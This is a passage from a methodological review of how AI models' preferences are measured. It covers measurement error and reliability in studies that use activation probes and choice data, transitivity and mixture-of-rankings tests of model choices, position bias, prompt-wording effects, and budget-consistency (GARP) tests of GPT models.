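Webb and colleagues first fitted the equation without e. The larger the difference in prefrontal activity between two goods, the more likely people were to choose the good that evoked more activity, and the less likely they were to switch when they saw the pair again. But the pairs on which people switched were spread across the whole range of ΔB, whereas the equation predicts that they cluster near zero, because the goods should be close in value. Errors in the reading would produce this spread, because two goods of nearly equal value can have a large ΔB by chance.

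Adding the measurement error term e to the equation raised the coefficient on prefrontal activity from 0.24 to 1.16 and the one on striatal activity from 0.69 to 3.32, about a fivefold increase in each. The estimated standard deviation of e was about 4.7 times σ, so its share of the variance is 4.7² / (4.7² + 1), or about 96%. Webb and colleagues attribute over 95% of the variance in their model to measurement error.

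Webb and colleagues add two caveats. They assume that e is unrelated to ΔB, although scanner error is part of both, so the corrected coefficient is probably still too small. They also treat the errors of different pairs as independent, although film–poster and film–book share any error in the film's reading. This inflates the estimate of e, and they regard the estimate as an upper bound. In their simulations, though, reproducing the scattered switches still took a large amount of error.

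Activity in the occipital control region had no detectable relation to choice, yet its coefficient also became five times larger, from 0.05 to 0.25, and its e was 4.76 times σ. If the region carries no value signal, e can't be scanner error around one. The estimate instead reflects how consistently people make choices that the reading fails to predict. If a stable term for each pair has 4.76 times the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation between the two occasions is 4.76² / (4.76² + 1) = 0.958, and two choices from the same pair will disagree arccos(0.958)/π = 9.3% of the time, which is the switching rate in the data.

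The fivefold increase has a similar explanation. A probit coefficient measures an effect in units of the unexplained noise. For the prefrontal data, that noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4.73²) = 4.83 without e in the equation and 1 with e included, so the coefficient rises from 0.24 to 0.24 × 4.83 = 1.16. The larger coefficient describes how steeply choices would change with the reading if e stayed fixed, but it can't be used to tell whether e comes from a noisy scanner, from value encoded elsewhere in the brain, or from activity that reflects something other than value. Repeating the choices separates stable disagreement from random choosing, but explaining the stable disagreement also requires repeating the reading.

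The lottery tickets show how much the correction achieves. Every ticket paid out half the time, so a ticket for a larger prize was always better than the $10 ticket, and participants always chose it. Without the correction, prefrontal activity implied that a larger prize would raise demand by about 2%. With the correction, the figure was about 10%, or 20% using the striatum, still far short of the participants' unanimous choice.

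The correction also cannot improve predictions of which good a person will pick, because multiplying every reading by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. With a separate coefficient for each person, predictions from prefrontal activity were correct for 60.3% of choices in the data used for fitting, with or without the correction. Predictions from each good's price and Amazon star rating were correct for about 65%, and predictions from all three measures for about 70%. Publicly available facts about the goods are therefore a demanding baseline for brain readings, as the text encoder is for probes.

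### Error in a predictor flattens its slope

The bias that worried Webb and colleagues is a general result, and it is easiest to derive for a straight line. Let y = βx + ε, where x is an option's true value and y is some outcome that depends on it. The researcher sees only x′ = x + m, where the error m is unrelated to x and ε. The least-squares slope of y on x′ is

Cov(x′, y) / Var(x′) = β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(m))

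Measurement error adds to the variance in the denominator but not to the covariance, so the slope moves towards zero. The reliability of the measurement, Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(m)), is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity of interest, x, rather than from the error, m. A reading with a reliability of 0.8 gives a slope 20% too shallow. In a probit equation the formula is only approximate, but the bias is generally still towards zero.

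Random error in y, by contrast, makes the estimated slope less precise but does not bias it. Many brain studies estimate how activity depends on value, so the scanner error is in y, where it is fairly harmless. When activity is used to predict choices, the same error is in x.

Probe studies can have measurement error in both the outcome and the predictor. When researchers train a probe, the fitted utilities are the outcome, so random errors in them do not systematically shrink the probe's weights, and more training tasks will average the errors out. (The penalty on large weights shrinks them deliberately.) When researchers then use the probe's readings to predict choices, the probe's errors are in the predictor and can flatten the curve relating readings to choice probabilities. A shallow curve could therefore mean that the language model's choices depend only weakly on what it represents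 as good, or that they depend on it strongly but the readings are poor.

### Error on both sides lowers the correlation

Studies of probes usually report a correlation, and here errors in either measurement matter. Let X be the value the probe is meant to read and Y the utility that perfect choice data would give. Their measured versions are X′ and Y′, with reliabilities r_X and r_Y. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true quantities, the covariance of X′ and Y′ equals the covariance of X and Y. Each standard deviation grows, though, because the variance of X′ is Var(X)/r_X and that of Y′ is Var(Y)/r_Y. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives

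corr(X′, Y′) = corr(X, Y) × √(r_X × r_Y)

Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that the observed correlation between two measures equals their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.95 and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the observed correlation will be 0.95 × √0.765 = 0.83. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can divide 0.83 by √0.765 to recover 0.95.

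Correcting a correlation for measurement error requires the errors in the two measures to be independent. If a researcher tests a probe against the same noisy utilities that trained it, the probe may have learned some of the noise. The shared errors then raise the observed correlation, and the correction raises it again, sometimes to an impossible value above 1. It therefore matters that Gilg and colleagues evaluated their probe on separate tasks with utilities from an independent run.

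The formula can be applied to Gemma-3-27B, at least on the choice side. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used about 15 comparisons per task and repeated the measurement three times with different random seeds. The repeated utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.94. When two measurements are equally good and have independent errors, the correlation between them is their reliability, so r_Y is about 0.94, and even a perfect reading would correlate with these utilities at only √0.94 = 0.97. The paper's probe correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.86. If those utilities are equally reliable, removing their noise raises the correlation to 0.86 / 0.97 = 0.89, so the noise accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.86 and 1.

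Doubling the number of comparisons per task would raise the highest attainable correlation only from 0.97 to 0.98. This is based on a reliability of 0.97, calculated with a standard formula for longer tests, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the current reliability.

Reliability also depends on how much the options differ. Gemma's task pool ranges from comic stories to bribery, so the true utilities vary a great deal and the errors are small by comparison. Within a narrower set, such as maths problems alone, the true utilities vary less, but the errors may be just as large. If the standard deviation of the true utilities halves and the errors stay the same, a reliability of 0.94 falls to 0.80. A probe can therefore correlate less well with utilities within a topic than across the whole pool, even if its individual readings are equally accurate in both.

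### The accuracy ceiling

Other studies report accuracy, the share of choices that the readings predict correctly. Randomness in a language model's choices limits this too. If the model picks option a over b with probability p, a predictor without access to the random draw does best by always naming the likelier option, and it will be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If the model splits 95/5 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, the highest possible expected accuracy is (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%, even for a predictor given the exact probabilities.

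The 77% pairwise accuracy in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* would be almost perfect if the ceiling were 77.5% and unimpressive if it were 95%. The ceiling depends partly on which pairs are tested. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, which the Gemma experiments also use, concentrates on options with similar scores, so its pairs are more closely matched than random ones and their ceiling is lower.

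Predicting majorities is easier than predicting single answers. In the example, the model's true majority choice is the better option on every pair, so a perfect predictor would score 100% if we knew the true majorities. With only twenty answers per pair, some of the 60/40 pairs will show a tie or a majority for the wrong option. If a coin toss settles the ties, the highest expected score is about 91%.

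Repeated choices allow a researcher to estimate the ceiling without knowing the probabilities. If two independent answers to the same pair disagree a fraction s of the time, the ceiling for single answers must lie between

1 − s and ½ (1 + √(1 − 2s))

The lower value applies if the model always makes the same choice on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and the higher value applies if all pairs are equally noisy. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, s was 9.3%, which puts the ceiling between 90.7% and 95.1%. Webb and colleagues calculate a similar benchmark, 95.2%, for a predictor that already knows how often each person picked each good from each pair. The participants' inconsistency therefore explains very little of why the match was only 56%, and most of the shortfall came from the reading.

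These bounds assume that the second answer does not depend on the first. People may remember what they picked, which would make them look more consistent. A language model given a fresh prompt has no access to its earlier answer, so the assumption is safer for models than for people.

A probe that reads each task alone has no information about which task will come first in the choice prompt. When a model answers "A" in both orders, as GPT-4o did with the $3,000 and the car, such a probe can be right only half the time. To estimate the highest accuracy such a probe could reach, researchers should randomise the order separately on each repeat. If they keep the order fixed, they will overestimate how well the probe could predict the model's choices.

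### Where the errors come from in a probe study

A second brain scan for the same good gives a different signal. A language model that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so probes have no equivalent of scanner noise. Repeating a reading therefore doesn't show whether the probe is accurate, because even a badly wrong probe will give the same result again. Errors in probe readings come from other parts of the procedure.

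Some of the measurement error is in the utilities, where refusals can distort the fit, as can the small number of comparisons. When the Gemma project repeated its procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the model refused about 35% of harmful requests. The project's report suggests that these refusals made the utilities for such tasks noisy, and that this noise probably explains why the probe performed poorly on them. An average reliability for the whole pool of tasks can hide noise in a single topic, including one that matters for safety, such as harmful requests.

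The probe's direction is also an estimate. Gilg and colleagues tested its stability by removing each of their five sources of tasks in turn and refitting both the utilities and the probe. The new utilities correlated with the old ones at between 0.931 and 0.990. The new probe directions had a cosine similarity with the original of between 0.705 and 0.959, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, caused the largest change in both. The cosine similarities aren't directly comparable with the correlations, so their lower values don't establish that the direction is less stable than the utilities. Two probes with different directions can give nearly the same readings if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Comparing both probes' readings on the same new tasks is a better test. Removing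 a source also changes the kind of task in the training set, so the results combine sampling error with real differences between sources.

Another source of error is the difference between the prompt in which the probe reads an option and the prompt in which the model chooses it. This corresponds roughly to Levy and colleagues scanning people before they chose, but the participants' values may have drifted at random over the hour, whereas the language model responds to specific changes in the text, such as a rival option and a position on the list. Gilg and colleagues found signs that position affects the choice when they copied activations from the end of one choice prompt into another. This flipped the model's choice about 84% of the time when the two prompts had the same tasks in opposite orders, and about 31% of the time when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. They tentatively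 conclude that the copied activations carry both the preferred task and the preferred position, which a reading of a single task can't contain.

Researchers could avoid this error by reading the model's activations on the choice prompt itself, much like scanning people while they choose. But they might then be decoding the decision instead of a valuation.

The wording of the prompt is another possible source of measurement error. Gemma's default persona has no persona prompt, so Gilg and colleagues checked whether adding "You are a helpful assistant" changed the results. On a sample of 200 tasks, the utilities measured with and without that sentence correlated at 0.975. With a correlation this high, neither random error nor the added sentence can have had much effect. The check didn't cover larger changes to the prompt, such as different instructions for how to choose.

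Each of these errors calls for repeating a different part of the study.

| Source of error | What to repeat | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Each choice prompt | How often the answers disagree |
| Few comparisons per option | The full set of choices, with new random seeds | The two sets of fitted utilities |
| Few training tasks | The probe's training, on different tasks | The two probes' readings of the same new tasks |
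| Reading outside the choice prompt | The reading, with various rivals and in both positions | The readings of the same option |
| Wording | Both measurements, with paraphrased prompts | Utilities and readings across wordings |

If a second full run of choices is too expensive, researchers can split the comparisons into two random halves and fit utilities to each. The correlation between the two sets of utilities understates the reliability of the full set because each is fitted to half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at 0.80, it gives a reliability of (2 × 0.80) / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 0.89 for the full set.

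The same logic applies to the probe. Suppose researchers train two probes on separate sets of tasks, and their readings of a third set correlate at 0.90. Two independent runs of choices on that third set give utilities that correlate at 0.85, and each probe correlates with each run at 0.83. Spearman's formula then gives a correlation of 0.95 without these random errors. If each probe had correlated with each run at only 0.60, the corrected figure would be 0.69, and the small numbers of choices and training tasks could not explain the remaining gap. The researchers would have to consider differences between the two prompts, patterns that a linear probe cannot capture, or the possibility that the model chooses on some basis other than the value the probe reads.

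Repetition can't expose an error that is the same every time. If a question's wording favours short tasks, it will do so in every run, so the utilities from different runs will correlate highly even though they are all wrong in the same way. The Bradley–Terry fit that ranked option B above option A, although A had the higher average value, would produce the same ranking from a million more choices. Two probes that both rely on a task's topic will likewise give similar readings. To detect such errors, researchers have to change how they measure, for instance by paraphrasing the question, fitting a different utility model or testing the probes on a topic absent from their training.

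## Tests of transitivity in models' pairwise choices

No single utility scale can reproduce a cycle of choices. Researchers have looked for cycles in language models' choices between outcomes, gambles, jokes, cities and moral violations. They usually find few, but they disagree about whether models have coherent preferences. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strict their tests are and whether they averaged over prompts before testing.

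### How often choices form a cycle

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models, the newest from late 2024, choose between pairs of their 500 outcomes. They drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how likely each model's choices among them were to form a cycle. The probability fell steeply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices for three pairs form a cycle.

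Utilities also fitted the choices of more capable models better. Across models, the share of held-out choices that the utilities predicted correctly correlated at 0.76 with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices correctly for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. GPT-4o was also decisive, and on an average pair it gave 90.3% of its answers to the option it chose more often. The random model gave 58.7%, since twenty random answers rarely split ten to ten. They put the logarithm of GPT-4o's cycle probability at −1.61, which means a probability of about 2.5% if the base is 10, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to be one of the models below 1%.

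Low cycle rates are easier to achieve when the options differ a lot, because three outcomes can't form a cycle if one clearly beats the other two. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model would have a cycle rate of 1% if it chose at random in 4% of the sets of three and ranked the rest consistently.

Models violate transitivity more often when the options are alike. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, also tests models as judges of such answers. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they exclude sets in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, and such sets can never be circular. Even so, the cycle rate clearly depends on the options as well as the model.

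### Gambles designed to produce cycles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to produce circular choices. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, through an 8/24 chance of $4.75, to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will pick the larger prize in each pair of neighbouring gambles. But when she compares the first gamble with the last, the difference in probability is too big to ignore, so she picks the smaller prize, which makes her choices circular.

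In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave five sets of this kind to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants. The experiment used six ways of writing the gambles, both orders of each pair and ten random seeds, and produced 60,000 choices.

For each model, set and format, Bayes factors compared two conditions, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unconstrained model that allows any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor here is the ratio of how probable the data are under the condition to how probable they are under the unconstrained model. A factor above 3.16 counted as substantial evidence for the condition, and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 fell below 0.316, ten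 for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from assistant-trained models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the chance as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize.

Song and colleagues found that the mixture described most models' choices best. But the researchers pooled the two orders before testing, so a model with no preferences could get the same result. After pooling, a model that always answers "Gamble 1" has picked each gamble in a pair ten times out of twenty. Choice probabilities near one half satisfy the triangle inequalities easily, so about 95% of the probabilities that remain plausible after seeing these data are consistent with a mixture, compared with 5% of possible probabilities before seeing any data. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, about 19, which would count as strong evidence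 for a mixture of rankings. For weak transitivity it would be about 1, because small departures from one half could go in any direction.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, kept the two orders separate. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by a small number of distinct concerns. The principles were authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, physical care and emotional care. They took six short descriptions of violations of each principle and sorted them into six blocks, from most to least severe by human ratings. The fifth block, for example, includes a man whipping his pony for breaking loose (physical care) and a coach celebrating with the team that has just beaten his own (loyalty).

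The researchers showed each model two violations, numbered 1 and 2, and asked for the number of the morally worse one. They tested all 21 pairs of the seven principles in both orders. There were 12 choice sets per model, or 60 across the five models, all run without a reasoning step. The researchers took the choice probabilities from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" rather than sampling answers.

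Each set was tested against three conditions. The weakest requires a single ranking to predict every majority choice. A stricter one requires the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. The mixture condition requires the model's choice probabilities to exactly match those produced by drawing rankings at random from some distribution.

| Sets that passed | Single ranking | Single ranking, at least 90% on every pair | Mixture of rankings |
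|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (of 12) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (of 12) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (of 12) | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (of 12) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (of 12) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models (of 60) | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

A pass rate of 60% is closer to a cycle rate of 1% than it looks, because each set contains 35 groups of three principles and a cycle in any one of them fails the whole set. The violations that Wasson and colleagues list amount to 39 cycles among 2,100 groups, or 1.9%. The rate for GPT-5.2 is 0.5%. If cycles occurred independently at a rate of 1.9%, about half of all sets would contain at least one. Random answers would do much worse, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. When a set contains just one cycle, as both of GPT-5.2's failed sets do, a single scale can still predict 20 of the 21 majority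 choices.

The mixture test is also so strict that a model can fail it while almost never departing from one ranking. For example, probabilities of 0.999 for a over b, 0.999 for b over c and 0.99 for a over c fail the triangle inequality because 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 = 1.008, just over the limit of 1. At least three of the eight sets that met the 90% condition failed the mixture test. For such sets, failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks stable values.

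The effect of order is harder to dismiss. When the researchers swapped the numbers of the two violations in every pair, the ranking or the list of cycles changed in 26 of 30 blocks. Some of these changes were tiny. In the first block, GPT-5.2 only exchanged authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking. Gemini's rankings of the fifth block, by contrast, are almost mirror images:

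- original order: physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty
- reversed order: loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care

Only emotional care and liberty keep their relative positions in both rankings. On the other 20 pairs, Gemini favoured the same number in both orders, regardless of which violation that number referred to. Both rankings still pass the single-ranking test, which can happen because position can itself produce a transitive pattern. If an experimenter writes every pair from one master list, with the earlier item first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list as its ranking.

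### What averaging over prompts creates and what it recovers

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies do before analysing choices. Four of the five models now passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical-care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed it on all 12 of its sets. The researchers call this discrepancy an aggregation artifact.

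The mathematics of mixtures explains part of this. If two sets of probabilities are each consistent with a mixture of rankings, so is their average, because an agent could follow the first mixture half the time and the second the other half. Averaging sets that pass the mixture test therefore never produces a failure, though averaging sets that fail can produce a pass. When the test is for a single ranking, averaging can change the result in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle.

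When position affects the answers, averaging over orders also pulls the probabilities towards one half, where almost any set of probabilities fits a mixture. The averaged ranking can still be meaningful, for example when a model gives options X, Y and Z fixed values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on the logit scale and adds 1 to whichever option comes first.

| | Earlier letter first | Later letter first | Average |
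|---|---|---|---|
| Y over X | 40% | 83% | 62% |
| Z over Y | 40% | 83% | 62% |
| Z over X | 55% | 90% | 73% |

If the experimenter always lists the alphabetically earlier option first, the model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Its values are coherent, and the cycle comes entirely from its position bias. Testing each order separately is therefore misleading here, whereas averaging over both orders recovers the correct ranking.

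Whether averaging recovers an existing ranking or creates a new one therefore depends on what varies between the prompts. Averaging over orders is a good way to remove position bias if the bias is about the same for every pair. But the severity blocks contain different violations. Physical care is represented by setting traps to kill stray cats in the first block and by hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler in the sixth, so a model could sensibly rank it differently in each. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and blocks together, so we can't tell from their result how much of the added coherence came from cancelling position bias.

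The five models' averaged ranking may also reflect a real difference in seriousness between the descriptions. People rated the physical-care violation as more serious than the loyalty violation in every block, and in some blocks by more than a point on a five-point scale. Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the individual ones, but their own results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth block. The average therefore describes at least some of GPT-5.2's choices fairly well, but it describes Gemini's poorly. A probe trained on Gemini's averages would often mispredict the model's answers to individual prompts.

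### Testing for one score plus noise

Choices can depart from a scale without forming cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles and also restricts the sizes of the choice probabilities. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four datasets of 50 items each. Two datasets have correct answers (which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two don't (which joke is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit). The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each dataset, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions. The options were labelled with randomly drawn letters.

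The researchers ranked the items by average win rate. For each group of three, they calculated how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what strong transitivity requires, then averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how much shortfall sampling error alone would produce, they fitted a curve relating the gap between two items' average win rates to the probability that one beats the other, requiring only that the curve never slope downward. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and calculated the shortfall in each.

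The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and dataset, and they remained larger when each version of the instructions and each order was analysed separately. The excess was sometimes trivial, such as 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but it was 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one outright cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

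Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences can explain the choices under any independent and identically distributed noise. That conclusion depends heavily on the noise being identically distributed. They describe their test as covering all random utility models, including the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, but that model estimates a separate spread for each outcome, so it can violate strong transitivity. So can a random utility model in the general sense, which is a random draw among rankings. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues propose instead is a model of this general kind.

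A probe that reads one option at a time can rank options correctly even when their spreads are unequal, but it cannot match a cycle. Unequal spreads cannot produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, so the number of cycles beyond what sampling error explains would be more informative here than the average shortfall.

The controls for order are also incomplete. When the researchers held order fixed, the item with the lower index number always came first, or always second. Position bias then favours one item in every pair by an amount unrelated to its value, which is what produced the cycle among X, Y and Z. Pooling the two orders avoids this problem if the bias is constant, and strong transitivity still failed in the pooled data. But those data also combine four versions of the instructions, and a model that responded differently to each version would look like a mixture. A test that pooled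 the orders within a single version of the instructions would rule out both explanations.

### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model holds several rankings, because it learned from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values, and that each answer draws on one of them. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and chance of answering at random. To test the fit, they held out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs and checked how well the fitted model predicted them. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

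The number of rankings varied widely. On the car dilemmas, the researchers estimated that Gemma 4 31B effectively used one ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B used 4.9, and people used 2.6. Gemma's ranking favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, much like the most common human ranking. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is less certain because the method allows at most five rankings. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

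Extra rankings don't necessarily represent different values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, two of its rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the dominant one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular cities. A researcher who found the same pattern in moral choices might well have called it a disagreement between value systems.

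Mixtures of rankings do not account for all the violations. The choices of Gemma 3 12B violated strong transitivity on all four datasets, but the method found only one ranking on three of them. Something else must have caused those violations, perhaps pairs that are hard to compare or a position bias that differs from pair to pair. The data also cannot show that a model follows one ranking consistently for any length of time, because each answer came from a fresh prompt and the fit depends only on how often each item beats each other item. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings lack independent validation and propose looking for them in models' reasoning or activations.

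Their results seem to contradict those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that nearly three times as many sets passed the test for a single ranking as passed the test for a mixture. One reason is that "a single ranking" means different things in the two studies. Wasson and colleagues require it to predict only which option is chosen more often in each pair, whereas the single Bradley–Terry model in the other study must also predict how often each option is chosen.

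The standard of success also differs. A mixture can fail to match 21 probabilities exactly and still predict unseen choices better than its competitor. Mixtures could therefore still predict better even though 47 sets failed the exact test, especially if many failed narrowly.

Pooling also favours the mixture, because combining prompts can only make it fit more easily. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to answers from eight combinations of instructions and order. When Wasson and colleagues analysed their own data, the mixture passed for 22% of sets before averaging and for four of five models afterwards. The Llama experiment with gambles, which also favoured mixtures, pooled the orders too.

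The two studies also measured choices differently. One sampled complete answers, while the other used the probabilities of the first token. For a model that answers immediately at temperature 1, the two methods should agree, apart from sampling error. They can differ for models that reason before answering, as several of the seven models did. Such a model may reason differently each time and reach a different answer, which is close to what a mixture describes. A probability taken before any reasoning cannot capture this variation. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make choices more transitive.

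### Wording and the option to abstain

Researchers can also change what a model appears to value by changing the question. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale made the model lean towards one country in each pair, while the five-point scale added a midpoint for "No preference". GPT-4o again ranked the countries on the four-point scale, but it chose the midpoint for every pair on the five-point scale.

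Khan and colleagues conclude that outputs like these are largely constructed in response to the question. But a model can have a slight lean and still call itself neutral when the option is available, just as a person might, and its developers may have trained it to say that all lives have equal value. The experiment does cast doubt on the size of the preference. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country with the curve

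U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). A rate of ten to one requires b₁ to exceed b₂ by only 2.3a. If the model's choices respond weakly to the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. A ranking can therefore be perfectly transitive and still reflect differences that would not affect the model's answers if the prompt didn't force a choice.

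Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in how people answered.

Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question among unrelated software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. The two findings are compatible, because a correlation over outcomes that range from mugs to asteroids mostly reflects large differences in value. A change of format could reverse many choices between closely valued options without lowering the correlation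 much. The robustness of a model's preferences, like its cycle rate, therefore depends on how close in value the options are.

They reply to worries about order by saying that a model answers "A" both times to express indifference, and some of the evidence fits this. They found order effects mainly on pairs where a model had no strong preference, and less often in larger models. When order did affect the answer, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", which could come from either a default for ties or a fixed letter bias. The reply is harder to apply to Gemini's mirror-image rankings. If repeating the same number meant indifference, Gemini would be indifferent between a man whipping his pony and a coach celebrating with the winning team, which people rated 2.9 and 1.8 for wrongness. Position bias seems a more likely explanation for those rankings.

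Another format change is relevant to probes, which usually read each option alone even though the model chooses between two. Khan and colleagues had models evaluate pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models either compared the two letters directly or rated each one separately. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average preference differed between these conditions by 0.03 to 0.17, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the six cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters had a much larger effect, up to 0.77. So a model's own separate ratings don't fully agree with its direct comparisons, and a probe that reads options one at a time may differ from the model's choices for the same reason.

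## Budget and portfolio choices, and utilities read from output scores

Choices between pairs reveal an order of preference, but choices under a budget also reveal how much of one good a chooser will give up for another. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods, where each point bought a stated amount of either. The four pairs were two assets with uncertain payoffs; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. For each pair, the researchers asked for 25 choices at randomly drawn prices, checked whether the 25 together satisfied GARP, and repeated this 100 times.

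Between 81 and 95 of the 100 sets satisfied GARP exactly, depending on the goods. The average CCEI, the efficiency index on which 1 means no violations, was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods. Human subjects who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

GPT-3.5 was much less consistent when the prompt presented the same budgets differently. Changing "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" lowered the average index to about 0.9 for three pairs of goods and to 0.698 for money shared with a stranger. Listing 11 possible splits, instead of letting the model name its own, lowered the averages to between 0.780 and 0.908. These changes also made people less consistent, but not as much.

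Lists reduce consistency less in later models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the asset and stranger tasks with four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores of at least 0.994 on both tasks. Presenting the choices as a list of 21 options made the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, less consistent, but not the two large ones.

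### How hard a budget test is to pass

A high score means little if almost any pattern of choices would earn it. The shopper in the earlier example spends $20 a week on apples and pears, whose prices swap between $1 and $2. She violates GARP only if she buys fewer than 6⅔ apples in the week when they are cheap and more than 6⅔ in the week when they are expensive. If she had no preferences and picked a random point on each week's budget line, each of these would have a probability of one third, so she would violate GARP one time in nine and pass this two-week test 89% of the time.

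The power of a test is the probability that it detects a chooser who should fail. Economists usually estimate it with a method that Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate many choosers who pick at random from each budget line and count how many violate GARP. More budgets create more chances for a contradiction. With 25 budgets, there are 300 pairs to compare, and Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of their simulated choosers violated GARP.

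Their test therefore rules out random choice, but a simple rule that ignores what the goods are could pass it. Suppose a model divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates in the prompt. If a point buys two units of one good or one unit of the other, the model puts 67 points on the first and 33 on the second. These choices maximise the utility function √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, so they satisfy GARP perfectly.

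GPT-3.5's choices look a lot like this rule's. When Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to them, the weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.51 for all four pairs, and the exponent was between 0.47 and 0.52. The rule corresponds to exactly 0.5 for both. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and their exponents from 0.33 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to value meat against tomatoes just as it values its own money against a stranger's. It may have done the same arithmetic on the numbers each time, a habit that could easily break down when the prompt states the prices the other way round.

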